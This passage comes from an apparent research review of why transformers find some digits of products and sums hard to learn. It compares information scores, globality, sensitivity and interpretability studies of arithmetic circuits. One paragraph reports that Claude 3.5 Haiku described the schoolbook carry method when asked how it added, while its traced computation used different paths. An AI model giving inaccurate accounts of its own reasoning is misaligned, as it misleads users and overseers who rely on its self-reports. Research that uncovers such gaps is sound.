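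A pattern like this doesn't show that the network uses the carry. To test whether it does, the researchers paired questions whose digit products in the thousands column had the same total, but where the carry into that column was 5 in one question and 10 in the other. They copied the internal state at the space before the thousands digit from the question with a carry of 5 into the question with a carry of 10, and let the network finish. If the network used the carry stored there, the answer digit should change to fit a carry of 5.

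The digit changed in this way in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying the state at any other token had almost no effect at those layers. The network therefore builds up a usable carry over several layers. In similar tests with carries that differed by other amounts, the thousands digit nearly always shifted by the expected amount.

The result was less clear for the ten-thousands digit. Its carry first had an effect at the space before the next higher digit, which comes earlier in the text, and only later at the space before the ten-thousands digit itself. Copying the state there changed the digit in just 15% of cases after the fifth layer. For this column and the two above it, the carry seems to be spread over more than one token.

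The experiment can't distinguish the carry from the running sum. The researchers matched the column totals, so the running sum changed by 5 whenever the carry did. The network may therefore be storing the running sum, which Bai and colleagues found with their probe. The remaining errors fit either possibility, because most were in the two middle digits and off by exactly one, as they would be if either the carry or the running sum were off by one.

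The paper says the model learned the digits in "carry-chain order", which is a little misleading. Carries travel from the last digit to the leading digit, whereas the model learned the digits from the outside in.

### What counts as the same data

Implicit chain of thought arguably changes the data as well as the training method. The questions and answers are the same, but for most of the training the model also sees the steps. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Learning through Internalization*, where they treat the gradual removal of steps as training on a sequence of different distributions, each easier to learn from than the final one.

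They prove that this can make a decisive difference for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. The answer depends on all the bits in those positions, and any smaller group of them gives no information about it. The proof shows that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the task from written steps and still solves it after the researchers remove the steps one by one. Learning it directly from questions and answers is computationally hard. Parity is an extreme version of the four-product column in the table above.

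Adding the steps changes the training data in a way that the scores, as Dziri and colleagues applied them to multiplication, don't cover. If we calculated information gain for the training text with the steps included, we would find that many tokens depend on only a few earlier ones. A defender of the scores can therefore cite the success of implicit chain of thought as support. The same argument works for the running-sum loss, but not for spaces, zeros or reversed answers.

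Changing the questions can matter as much as changing the format. For five-digit multiplication, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* tried adding layers, reversing the answers and using a larger share of easy questions in which all but one digit of the second operand were fixed at zero.

| Changes to the one-layer baseline | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
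| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and more easy questions | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Extra layers and reversed answers leave the information scores unchanged, but easy questions raise them, because in those questions each middle digit depends on a single product and a carry. Adding the easy questions raised accuracy from 8.7% to 99.9%, which is consistent with the scores. However, easy questions did not help the one-layer model, and without reversed answers even a 12-layer model got only 79.1%. The paper's training run was also rather short, at 2,000 batches of 64 questions, so some of the failures might have disappeared with more training.

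### Learned first, learned by default, or learned at all

A defender of the information scores can reply that they were only meant to forecast what a model learns first or by default. The forecast of which digits are learned first holds up fairly well. Models learned the last and leading digits early in both the failing and successful runs of Bai and colleagues, and again in the runs with spaces. They also learned the leading digit first in the addition experiments described earlier. The hundreds digit in the failing model is an exception, so the forecast is more reliable for the first and last digits of a product than for the digits next to them.

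"By default" is harder to defend, because someone has to say which training counts as the default. Shen and colleagues' models got 8%, 28%, 73% or 100% of four-digit multiplications right, depending on the number format. None of these formats is more natural for a transformer than the others. A forecast that a model will fail to learn the middle digits has to specify the format, the number of layers and the amount of data, and it is then no longer based mostly on the score.

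Researchers who attribute the failure to the training method can claim that a transformer is able to learn the middle digits from questions and answers alone, but they can't yet predict which changes will work. Shen and colleagues had reason to expect that zeros and reversed answers would help, but nobody has shown why spaces between the digits make such a difference. The running-sum calculation does explain why that target helped, using the same kind of reasoning as the information scores.

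They also can't claim that a model with perfect accuracy has learned a general procedure for multiplication. Bai and colleagues tested their successful models on 1,000 new questions, all with four-digit operands like those in training. Tsilivis and colleagues studied how well such success carries over to other inputs, using simpler tasks such as keeping a running total that resets to 0 when it reaches a fixed number. As they removed more of the written steps, their models became less accurate on inputs drawn from a different distribution. Removing the steps by the end of training can evidently replace a general procedure with one that works mainly on the kind of question used in training.

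## Why informative digits are not always easy to learn

All the scores rest on the assumption that a model learns an output digit sooner if a few input digits carry more information about it. On that assumption, the last digit of a product should be easier than the first, because two input digits determine it exactly. But Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found the reverse in three open language models.

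### Good first digits, poor last digits

The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all read and write one digit per token. Each prompt contained two solved multiplications and a third to complete. To measure confidence, the researchers switched off a random 10% of the network's units (dropout), ran each question 100 times and counted how often the correct digit was the model's top choice. The table gives averages over ten problems.

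| Model | First digit, 5×5 digits | Last digit, 5×5 digits | Last digit, 5×5, with all earlier digits supplied | Last digit, 2×2 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 11% | 25% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86% | 13% | 43% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 22% | 55% | 74% |

The first-digit results fit the scores reasonably well. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models round the operands, so that 592 × 392 becomes 600 × 400 and the answer begins with 2. The last-digit results don't fit the scores, because the models applied the last-digit rule much less reliably to longer operands, even though the rule and its score of 1 are the same for operands of any length.

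Part of the failure may be unrelated to multiplication. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both Llama models most often output the end-of-answer symbol in place of the sixth digit. Both solved examples in that prompt had five-digit answers, so the models may have copied that length. A model that stops one digit early is marked wrong on the last digit even if it can compute 2 × 2 = 4. On five-digit operands, all three models scored below the 27% that a model would get by always answering 0. This also suggests that something other than a missing rule lowered the scores, although ten problems are too few to be sure.

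The dropout method is another reason for caution. The researchers don't know whether the developers trained these models with dropout, but infer that they did because the output stays readable when dropout is on. If dropping units disrupts exact calculation more than rough estimation, the test itself would hurt predictions of the last digit more than predictions of the first.

Fine-tuned models don't show the problem. Deng and colleagues' models got the last digit right more than 95% of the time, even with the smallest training set of 6,480 questions, and GPT-4 almost never missed it. So the rule is easy to learn from a dataset of multiplication questions. In ordinary text, the rough size of a number matters in most passages that mention one, but the exact last digit of a long product hardly ever does. The score is calculated from a dataset of evenly distributed questions, which Llama 2 never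 trained on.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) shows more directly that the scores leave out something that affects accuracy. It tested GPT-4 on multiplying numbers with two to five digits and found that, for at least some lengths, accuracy depended on which number came first. Swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer or how informative each digit is about it.

The closest later study, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), gave 16,991 multiplications to five small open models. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average, so its first digits must usually have been right. Its other errors look more like the U-shaped accuracy of fine-tuned models than like Llama 2's failure at the end. On problems with one- or two-digit operands, it gave about 3,000 wrong answers, and the tens digit was wrong in 2,920 of them. The paper's totals imply only 622 wrong tens digits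 on the 8,000 larger problems, while the hundreds digit was wrong in 1,670 of the 3,000 three-digit by three-digit problems. The rule for the tens digit doesn't depend on the length of the operands, but the model seems to have predicted that digit much more accurately when it was no longer in the middle of the answer.

### Digits that matter only together

A problem with two five-digit operands has ten input digits, so there are 1,023 possible sets of input digits for each output digit. Only 55 of these contain one or two digits, the sizes that Dziri and colleagues scored for multiplication. Scoring the rest would still not show which set to choose, because the full set of ten digits always scores 1 and the score includes no rule for weighing a higher value against a larger set.

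A search that adds one digit at a time can also miss a rule entirely. For example, the last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of both operands, but neither digit alone gives any information about it. The problem is only slightly less severe for products. The hundreds digit of a product depends on the last three digits of each operand. Knowing all of these six digits except the hundreds digit of one operand still leaves 2.36 of the original 3.32 bits of uncertainty, and adding the sixth digit removes the rest.

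Bolton and colleagues found an error pattern that shows what a model can learn before it learns such a rule. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. The table gives the best possible accuracy on the tens digit for operands of at least three digits.

| Known input digits | Even or odd | Exact digit |
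|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 12% |
| Both last digits | 63% | 15% |
| Both last digits and one tens digit | 75% | 27% |
| Last two digits of each operand | 100% | 100% |

Whether the digit is even or odd becomes clear in steps, while the exact digit stays mostly unknown until the set is complete. The last two digits give 0.33 bits of information about the tens digit, of which 0.24 bits concern only whether it is even or odd. Someone who had split the score this way could have predicted that a model would first learn whether the digit is even or odd.

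They could not have predicted which model it would be. All the models answered the same questions. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, although that model gave more correct answers overall than the larger model in its family. It was about 45% for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, no better than chance.

### Measuring information from a limited sample

So far the information values have come from counting every possible question. Researchers who estimate them from a training set usually put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information, and the result is too high on average. A standard approximation for the excess, in bits, is

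(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of possible values and N is the number of examples. Take the largest training set of Deng and colleagues, with 64,800 questions, and a set of three input digits. There are 1,000 input combinations and ten output values, so the excess is 999 × 9 / (2 × 64,800 × 0.693), or about 0.1 bits. The reason is that each combination occurs only about 65 times. Even if the output digit is completely random, its ten values won't occur equally often in 65 examples, and the formula counts the unevenness as information.

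An error of 0.1 bits is as large as some of the real effects. Once the carry is known, one operand's digit gives 0.05 bits about the last digit of a four-number sum, which is half the size of the error. The error is also nearly a third of the 0.33 bits in the previous example.

The excess grows quickly with the size of the set, from about 0.01 bits for two digits to about 1 bit for four. Sets of the same size have nearly the same excess, so we can still rank them against each other, but a comparison between small and large sets will favour the large ones. This affects any test of whether models learn the rules with the fewest digits first, because that test has to compare sets of different sizes. For short operands, a researcher can correct for this by counting all the questions. For longer ones, the researcher can shuffle the answers, recalculate the score and subtract the result from the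 original score.

The network can also memorize these chance patterns, which are real regularities of that particular training set. Doing so lowers its training loss without making it better at new questions. The word "spurious" describes these patterns better than it describes any of the digit rules.

### Tokens that hold several digits

The scores treat each digit as a separate feature, but a model with multi-digit tokens doesn't receive digits individually. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 1234 becomes 123 and 4. The last digit then shares a token with one or two others in some numbers and stands alone in others. The network has to learn from examples that 45, 345 and 5 end in the same digit, because the tokens don't show it.

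Grouping digits into tokens also changes the answer. When 232064 is split into 232 and 064, the model has to predict the easy last digit together with the much harder hundreds digit. Scoring that prediction by tokens would require considering a million combinations of two three-digit operands, far more than the number of examples in most of these experiments.

Models with such tokens still seem to recover the digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on sums of several numbers. About 80% of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, and often not the units digit. A model that treated numbers as points on a line would more often be off by a small amount. These errors fit the digit-by-digit processing that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B and in other models with either kind of token. Digit-level scores can therefore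 be meaningful for such models, but they don't account for the model having to learn which digits each token contains.

It is hard to say how much this work matters, because models with different tokens usually differ in other ways too. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) suggests that single-digit tokens explain why Goat, a LLaMA model fine-tuned for arithmetic, beat GPT-4 at adding and subtracting large numbers. But Goat could multiply long numbers only by writing out the steps, so single-digit tokens did not make the middle digits of a product easy. Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits to make Llama 3.2 read each one separately, and the even-or-odd pattern still did not appear. Gemma 4 has single-digit tokens and did not show the pattern either. However, both models got fewer than 30% of the answers right and may have been guessing too often for any pattern to be visible.

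### Globality: how many tokens before any information appears

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on joint dependence, called the globality degree. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, carry non-negligible information about the target. Information is non-negligible if, as the input length n grows, the mutual information shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

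The information scores use this same quantity. Relative information gain measures how much a given set of digits reveals, while globality measures how many digits are needed to reveal a useful amount. For the parity of k chosen bits, the globality degree is k (as long as k is at most half the input), because no smaller group of those bits reveals anything about the parity.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. They prove one direction, that high globality prevents learning, for one task and under technical assumptions. In that task, the input is a shuffled list of links that form either one large loop or three small ones, and the model must predict which. Every small part of the list looks the same in both cases. In experiments on a similar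 task with one loop or two, a model with 10 million parameters did not learn the task within 100,000 training steps when the smaller loops had seven or more links.

The degree is 1 for the leading and last digits of a product. It is 2 for the last digit of a two-number sum and 4 for that of a four-number sum, which may be why the model of Zhao and colleagues needed the thousands digit to start learning. The degree for the middle digit of a product grows with the length of the operands, because the information in any fixed number of digits falls exponentially as the operands get longer. If a column adds up m products of random digits, the total is even with probability 1/2 + 1/2^(m+1), so even this simple regularity nearly disappears after a few products.

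Amiri and colleagues point out a flaw in the definition of globality. The token counts in a bit string give the number of 1s, and therefore the parity of all the bits, so computing that parity has low globality and should be easy. But transformers are notoriously bad at it. The same problem would arise with summing a long list of single digits, because the counts alone determine the total.

The measure is also hard to apply to any particular experiment, because it describes what happens as inputs grow, and for four-digit operands every degree is a constant. Abbe and colleagues add that causal masking (letting each token attend only to earlier ones) or a suitable encoding of positions could make some high-globality functions learnable. Details of this kind made the middle digits learnable in the training experiments described earlier.

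### Sensitivity: how many digits would change the answer

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) starts from average sensitivity, the count of answer-changing bit flips described earlier. For n bits, parity has a sensitivity of n, since every flip changes the answer. Majority vote has a sensitivity of roughly √n, and copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

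Their main theorem relates a function's sensitivity to the weights of a transformer that computes it. Suppose the function has outputs +1 and −1 and average sensitivity s on inputs of length n. When n is large, a random change to the weights, however small, changes the output by a mean squared amount of at least s/n, minus a term that becomes small in wide networks. For parity, s/n is 1. The weights that solve the task are therefore isolated, and nearly all nearby weights compute a different function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it has little to guide it towards such a solution.

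When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer. Solutions for the other functions were far less fragile, and their fragility hardly changed with length. In another experiment, transformers were trained on only part of the data for a random function of ten bits. They generalized to the remaining inputs with a function less sensitive than the true one, especially when there were few training examples.

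The definition covers only bits, but *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a version for any discrete input, which counts the separate parts of the input that change the output when altered. For digits, we can take the chance that replacing a digit with a different random one changes the answer, and add these chances over all the digits. The table lists this sum with the other measures.

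| Output digit | Information in the best single input digit | Globality degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a product | 0.68 bits | 1 | 1.6 |
| Leading digit of a product | 0.58 bits | 1 | Hardly changes with length |
| Last digit of a two-number sum | 0 bits | 2 | 2 |
| Last digit of a four-number sum | 0 bits | 4 | 4 |
| Middle digit of a long product | Almost 0 bits | Grows with length | Grows with length |

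When two five-digit numbers are multiplied, the fifth digit of the product from the right depends on all ten input digits, and on average between eight and nine of them would each change it if altered. All three measures therefore predict that the middle digits of a product are hard to learn, but their predictions differ for sums. In a long two-number sum, a digit far from the right-hand end has a sensitivity of only about 2.8, because altering either input digit in its own column always changes it, while digits in lower columns affect it only through the carry. Sensitivity thus predicts that these digits are learnable even though no single input digit gives any information about them, and small transformers do learn to add.

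Transformers don't always learn binary addition well, although the sensitivity theory classes it as easy. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories, including sensitivity, with experiments on a common set of tasks. Its four-layer transformers learned binary addition only for short inputs, and results varied widely between random seeds. But an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, so rare errors on single digits could make long sums look unlearnable. The sensitivity theory correctly predicted what models could learn on inputs of the training length for six of the nine tasks it covers. None of the seven theories explained all the results, and their predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than their predictions that it is easy.

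Whether a transformer learns parity depends on how researchers train it. Altabaa and colleagues could not get a transformer to fit the training data for eight-bit parity, and its accuracy stayed between 50% and 59%. Hahn and Rofin obtained 39 successful runs with 25 bits, although they discarded the runs that failed.

Other work from 2026 has extended the theory without closing the gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that the sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow only slightly faster than √n, so one layer is too few for parity. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) considers functions for which every input has at least one bit that changes the output when flipped. It proves that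 a randomly initialized transformer will almost never compute such a function once inputs are long enough, and concludes that copying the first bit should be effectively unlearnable. By the same reasoning, so should the last digit of a sum, because changing the last digit of either number changes it. Transformers learn both tasks on short inputs, so the prediction can only apply to much longer ones.

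A preference for insensitive functions does more damage when the inputs contain errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies models trained on corrupted inputs, with answers calculated from the clean ones. The best predictor for such data is usually less sensitive than the true rule, and transformers typically learn that predictor instead of the rule. If some operands in a training text had misprinted digits, a model might do better during training by estimating the product than by multiplying exactly.

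High sensitivity doesn't always prevent learning, however. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025), which counts arithmetic among the high-sensitivity tasks, cites earlier findings that normalization, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and writing the output one token at a time can make such functions learnable without changing the functions themselves.

### Availability: how easily a network can extract a feature

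*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the information scores combine. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. High availability can make a network rely on a feature more than its predictivity justifies.

Hermann and colleagues hid two features in vectors of 100 numbers so that they could vary reliability and availability independently. One feature alone gave the correct label 90% of the time and the other 85% of the time, but the less reliable one had 64 times the amplitude. An ideal classifier would have corrected for the difference in amplitude. The trained networks relied too heavily on the less reliable feature, and more so when they had more layers. The same happened with images in which the less reliable cue was a larger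 shape. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that a bias towards the more available feature appears with a common nonlinear activation function and disappears in a purely linear network.

They did not test transformers, and a digit token has no obvious amplitude. But the idea fits the results of Shen and colleagues rather well, since adding leading zeros to the operands made the digits easier to find without changing how predictive any of them was.

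Availability might also explain why Llama 2 and Mistral often get the last digit wrong. A model that writes from left to right can use the two operands' last digits only if it can identify the final position in the answer, which depends on the size of the product. A researcher could test this by giving the answer's number of digits in the prompt. If the last digit then became much more accurate, the models had already learned the rule and lacked only the information about where to apply it.

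Explanations based on availability can easily become circular, because we can call any digit that a model fails to learn "unavailable". Hermann and colleagues avoided this by setting each feature's availability before training. A forecast would need a comparable measure of each operand digit's availability, perhaps how accurately a simple probe can read the digit from the network's internal state before the model has learned to multiply.

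## What trained models compute internally

A probe can show that a network's internal state contains a digit or a carry, but not that the network uses it to produce the answer. Accuracy also can't show that a model uses a predicted shortcut, because the model may get right exactly the digits that the shortcut would and still compute them another way.

### What accuracy by position cannot show

A correct last digit doesn't show whether a model multiplied only the two last digits or worked out the whole product. Both methods give the right last digit for every pair of operands, so no test of that digit can distinguish them. A rough estimate and an exact calculation also agree on most leading digits, but they could differ on questions whose products lie just above or below a round number.

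Researchers can test whether a model computes the last digit of a product separately from the others by intervening on its activations, the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. For example, they can disable the part that estimates the product's size. If the model computes the last digit separately, the leading digits will go wrong and the last digit will stay right. If it derives every digit from one calculation, all of them should become less accurate.

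Ablation means setting an activation to zero, or to its average over many questions, to find out whether the model needs it. Patching means copying in the activation from a different question, as in the carry experiments described earlier. Ablation needs a control because damage to almost any large part of a network lowers accuracy. A drop in accuracy is good evidence that the model needs a part only if disabling a random part of the same size causes a much smaller drop.

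### Neurons that respond to ranges, remainders and patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied these methods to four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They gave it short questions such as "226 − 68 =", with operands up to 300 and answers that fit in a single token, and kept only the questions it answered correctly.

Patching one component at a time showed that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. Each neuron computes one number from the internal state and, when that number is large, makes certain output tokens more or less likely. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep most of the model's preference for the correct answer.

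Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of operands, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. Another responds when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, and a third to sums that end in 64. None of these rules gives the answer alone. For 226 − 68, several neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they raise it above the scores of other numbers. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

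The systematic classification compared two equally long lists for each neuron and rule: the questions that fit the rule and the questions that activated the neuron most. If the lists overlapped by more than 60%, the neuron received that rule's label. This method labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. However, the threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all questions have an even first operand, so a neuron with no pattern would overlap with that rule by about 50%. A rule such as "the result ends in 64" covers only about 1% of results, so a 60% overlap is strong evidence.

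Disabling neurons showed that their labels have some predictive value. When the researchers disabled all neurons with a given label, accuracy on questions that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell less. In another test, they disabled the neurons that best matched the rules that applied to a question. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest training checkpoint they tested.

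Nikankin and colleagues report that the components they identified account for 96% of the model's performance on these questions. This figure compares the correct token's score with the highest score of any token, so a correct token that scores slightly below the highest still gets nearly full credit. They calculated it to test whether they had found the right components, before labelling any neurons, so it does not show that the labels describe 96% of what those components do.

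The explanation is weakest for the model's mistakes. The questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, the opposite of what we would expect if it failed because too few rules applied. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the neurons gave only slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model was wrong.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons when an arithmetic problem is written in different formats. They gave three Llama models each problem in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats, and disabling these neurons reduced performance much more than disabling random ones.

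When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. This shows that these neurons carry the answer, but not how they compute it, since the copied activations came from a run that had already solved the same problem. The neurons mattered across formats, but their labels were less stable. In Llama 3 8B, only 54% of them kept exactly the same types of rule in all three formats for addition, and 20% for multiplication.

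### Two paths to 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, using the method from its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. This method approximates the model's neurons with 30 million artificial units, called features, that are easier to interpret. The researchers map which features influence which others when the model answers a given question, and test the map by intervening on the original model.

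For 36 + 59, the map shows two paths:

- One path is approximate. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other finds the exact last digit. Features for operands ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for that combination, and this leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, so combining the paths gives the correct sum. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

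When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, in which 6 + 9 makes 15, the 1 carries over, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. Lindsey and colleagues also mapped how the model produced the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process. Its description is partly right, since it does combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the map corresponds to carrying a 1.

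The map shows no carry, but this is weaker evidence than the two paths it does show, because the method could have missed a carry. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism.

The researchers found causal evidence for the last-digit path in academic citations. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active there when a journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its first volume ends in 9. For example, the model predicts the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed to match 9 + 9 and the decade stayed the same, as we would expect if separate paths produce them.

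### Numbers as angles

Other researchers describe the same kind of computation geometrically, using Fourier features. A Fourier feature represents a number as a position on a circle that repeats after a fixed period. With a period of 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share one position. A network can add two numbers by adding their angles. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) introduced this idea for language models, based mainly on a fine-tuned GPT-2.

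| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it shows about 95 | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Equals 95, if the sum is below 100 | 3.6° |

The circle with a period of 100 is enough for this sum in principle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. The circles with shorter periods can't show how large the sum is, but they separate neighbours clearly. The long circle therefore gives the approximate sum and the short ones narrow it to the exact value, much as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku do.

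Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles with these four periods and a straight line for size in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Together they form a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they changed an operand, then replaced the network's internal state at that operand with one calculated from the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2. Restoring the real internal state raised it by 8.3, and using a state calculated from a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.1.

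The helix worked less well for some other tasks. For multiplying a number by 1.5, it recovered 5.2 of a possible 7.9, less than a general-purpose summary of the internal state with the same number of components. Multiplication has no rule for combining angles as simple as the one for addition, where the angles add.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the circles to individual neurons. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total in that layer, that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Disabling all 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they disabled every other neuron in the layer instead, accuracy was still 86%. (All the other layers remained intact, so this does not mean that 28 neurons can add.)

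The same neurons help answer questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, instead of using a circle with a period of 12 to match the repeating months. In experiments, copying the relevant part of the internal state from the months question into an ordinary addition made the model output 14. Copying it from 6 + 8 into a months question usually made the model answer February.

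The months task also shows that a model can add correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama often fails on questions such as which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues copied the internal state from months questions Llama had got wrong into an addition problem. Llama then produced the correct sum, such as 30 for the October question, in 63% of cases. In those cases the error came in converting the sum back to a month, but a score based on final answers would count them as failures of addition.

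### How the circuits compare with the forecasts

Dziri and colleagues made their forecasts about products, but the same reasoning applies to sums. The operands' leading digits should roughly indicate the sum's size, and their last digits should determine its last digit. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku match this well, as does the group of neurons for the units digit that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

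However, combining these two shortcuts would not always give the correct sum. For 36 + 59, the leading digits 3 and 5 and a final digit of 5 leave two possible sums, 85 without a carry from the last column and 95 with one. Six pairs of last digits give a final 5 without a carry and four give it with one, so a model using only these shortcuts would do best to guess 85, which is wrong. Over all pairs of two-digit numbers, including single-digit numbers written with a leading zero, choosing the more likely sum gives the right answer 75% of the time.

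Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the same sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, so it must have had some way to account for the carry. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the approximate path could do this, because its features distinguish numbers near 36 from numbers near 30. The last digits therefore affect the approximate path as well as the path that uses them exactly. A forecast that assigns each output digit its own small set of input digits omits their effect on the approximate path.

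The scores also can't identify some of the features involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for operands that end in 9, but one operand's last digit alone gives no information about the sum's last digit, so the feature is useful only as an input to a later step. Other features represent only part of the information in a digit. Knowing whether each operand is even or odd gives 1 of the 3.32 bits in the sum's last digit, and knowing their remainders after division by 5 gives the other 2.32. Llama has neurons for both of these partial rules, which a search over whole digits would miss.

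These studies don't test the forecast that attracted the most attention, that models fail on the middle digits of long products. Their questions have answers below 1,000, and their most detailed results are for addition. Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads to account for most of Llama 3 8B's performance on multiplication, compared with 6 for each of the other operations.

### A bag of heuristics or an unfamiliar algorithm

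Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with many memorized rules whose effects add up, rather than with a robust algorithm or simple memorization. They regard Fourier features as only part of this mixture. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead describe a definite procedure called the Clock algorithm. The network places each operand on a helix, moves both to the final token position, combines them into the helix for the sum, and reads the answer from it.

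The two studies used almost the same models, and their dispute is partly about terminology. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' patterns, and it also marks a position on the circle with a period of 10. Even the schoolbook method includes memorized rules, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Finding neurons that follow simple rules therefore can't settle the dispute. That depends on whether the rules combine into a method that works for every pair of operands.

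If models do arithmetic with heuristics, those heuristics should cover some questions poorly for no arithmetical reason. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that failed to respond to some questions that fit the neurons' labels. But some of these failures may come from the labelling. They note that a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200", so it appears to miss the numbers from 100 to 104.

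If a network uses the Clock algorithm, setting the angles on all its circles to match any chosen sum should make it output that sum. When Feucht and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, the answers mostly changed to the chosen target, even for questions about months and weekdays. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the algorithm predicts a specific new answer. However, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests other parts of the network were still contributing to the original answer.

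Disabling particular neurons is less useful for deciding between the accounts. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons that separate odd from even sums, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. The circle account predicts this shift, but so does an account in which the model combines rules, with one favouring a range and another favouring odd numbers.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a way to connect the two accounts by proposing that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it to a digit, with some noise. Such a model could apply the same procedure to every question and still make mistakes, mostly when the quantity is near a rounding boundary. Errors would then be evidence against an algorithm only if they did not cluster near those boundaries.

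The accounts might also differ on longer numbers, since the schoolbook method works for operands of any length, but the circles don't extend indefinitely either. All six periods that Feucht and colleagues found divide 100 evenly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The model sometimes answered 114 when the researchers copied in its internal state for 14. If this is an algorithm, it needs something else to supply the hundreds, and still more for numbers that span several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

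Training data could also matter. Satariyan and colleagues' small multiplication model represents the carry as an angle, while large language models use heuristics. They think these findings are compatible because training on ordinary text never forced the large models to learn a systematic carry.

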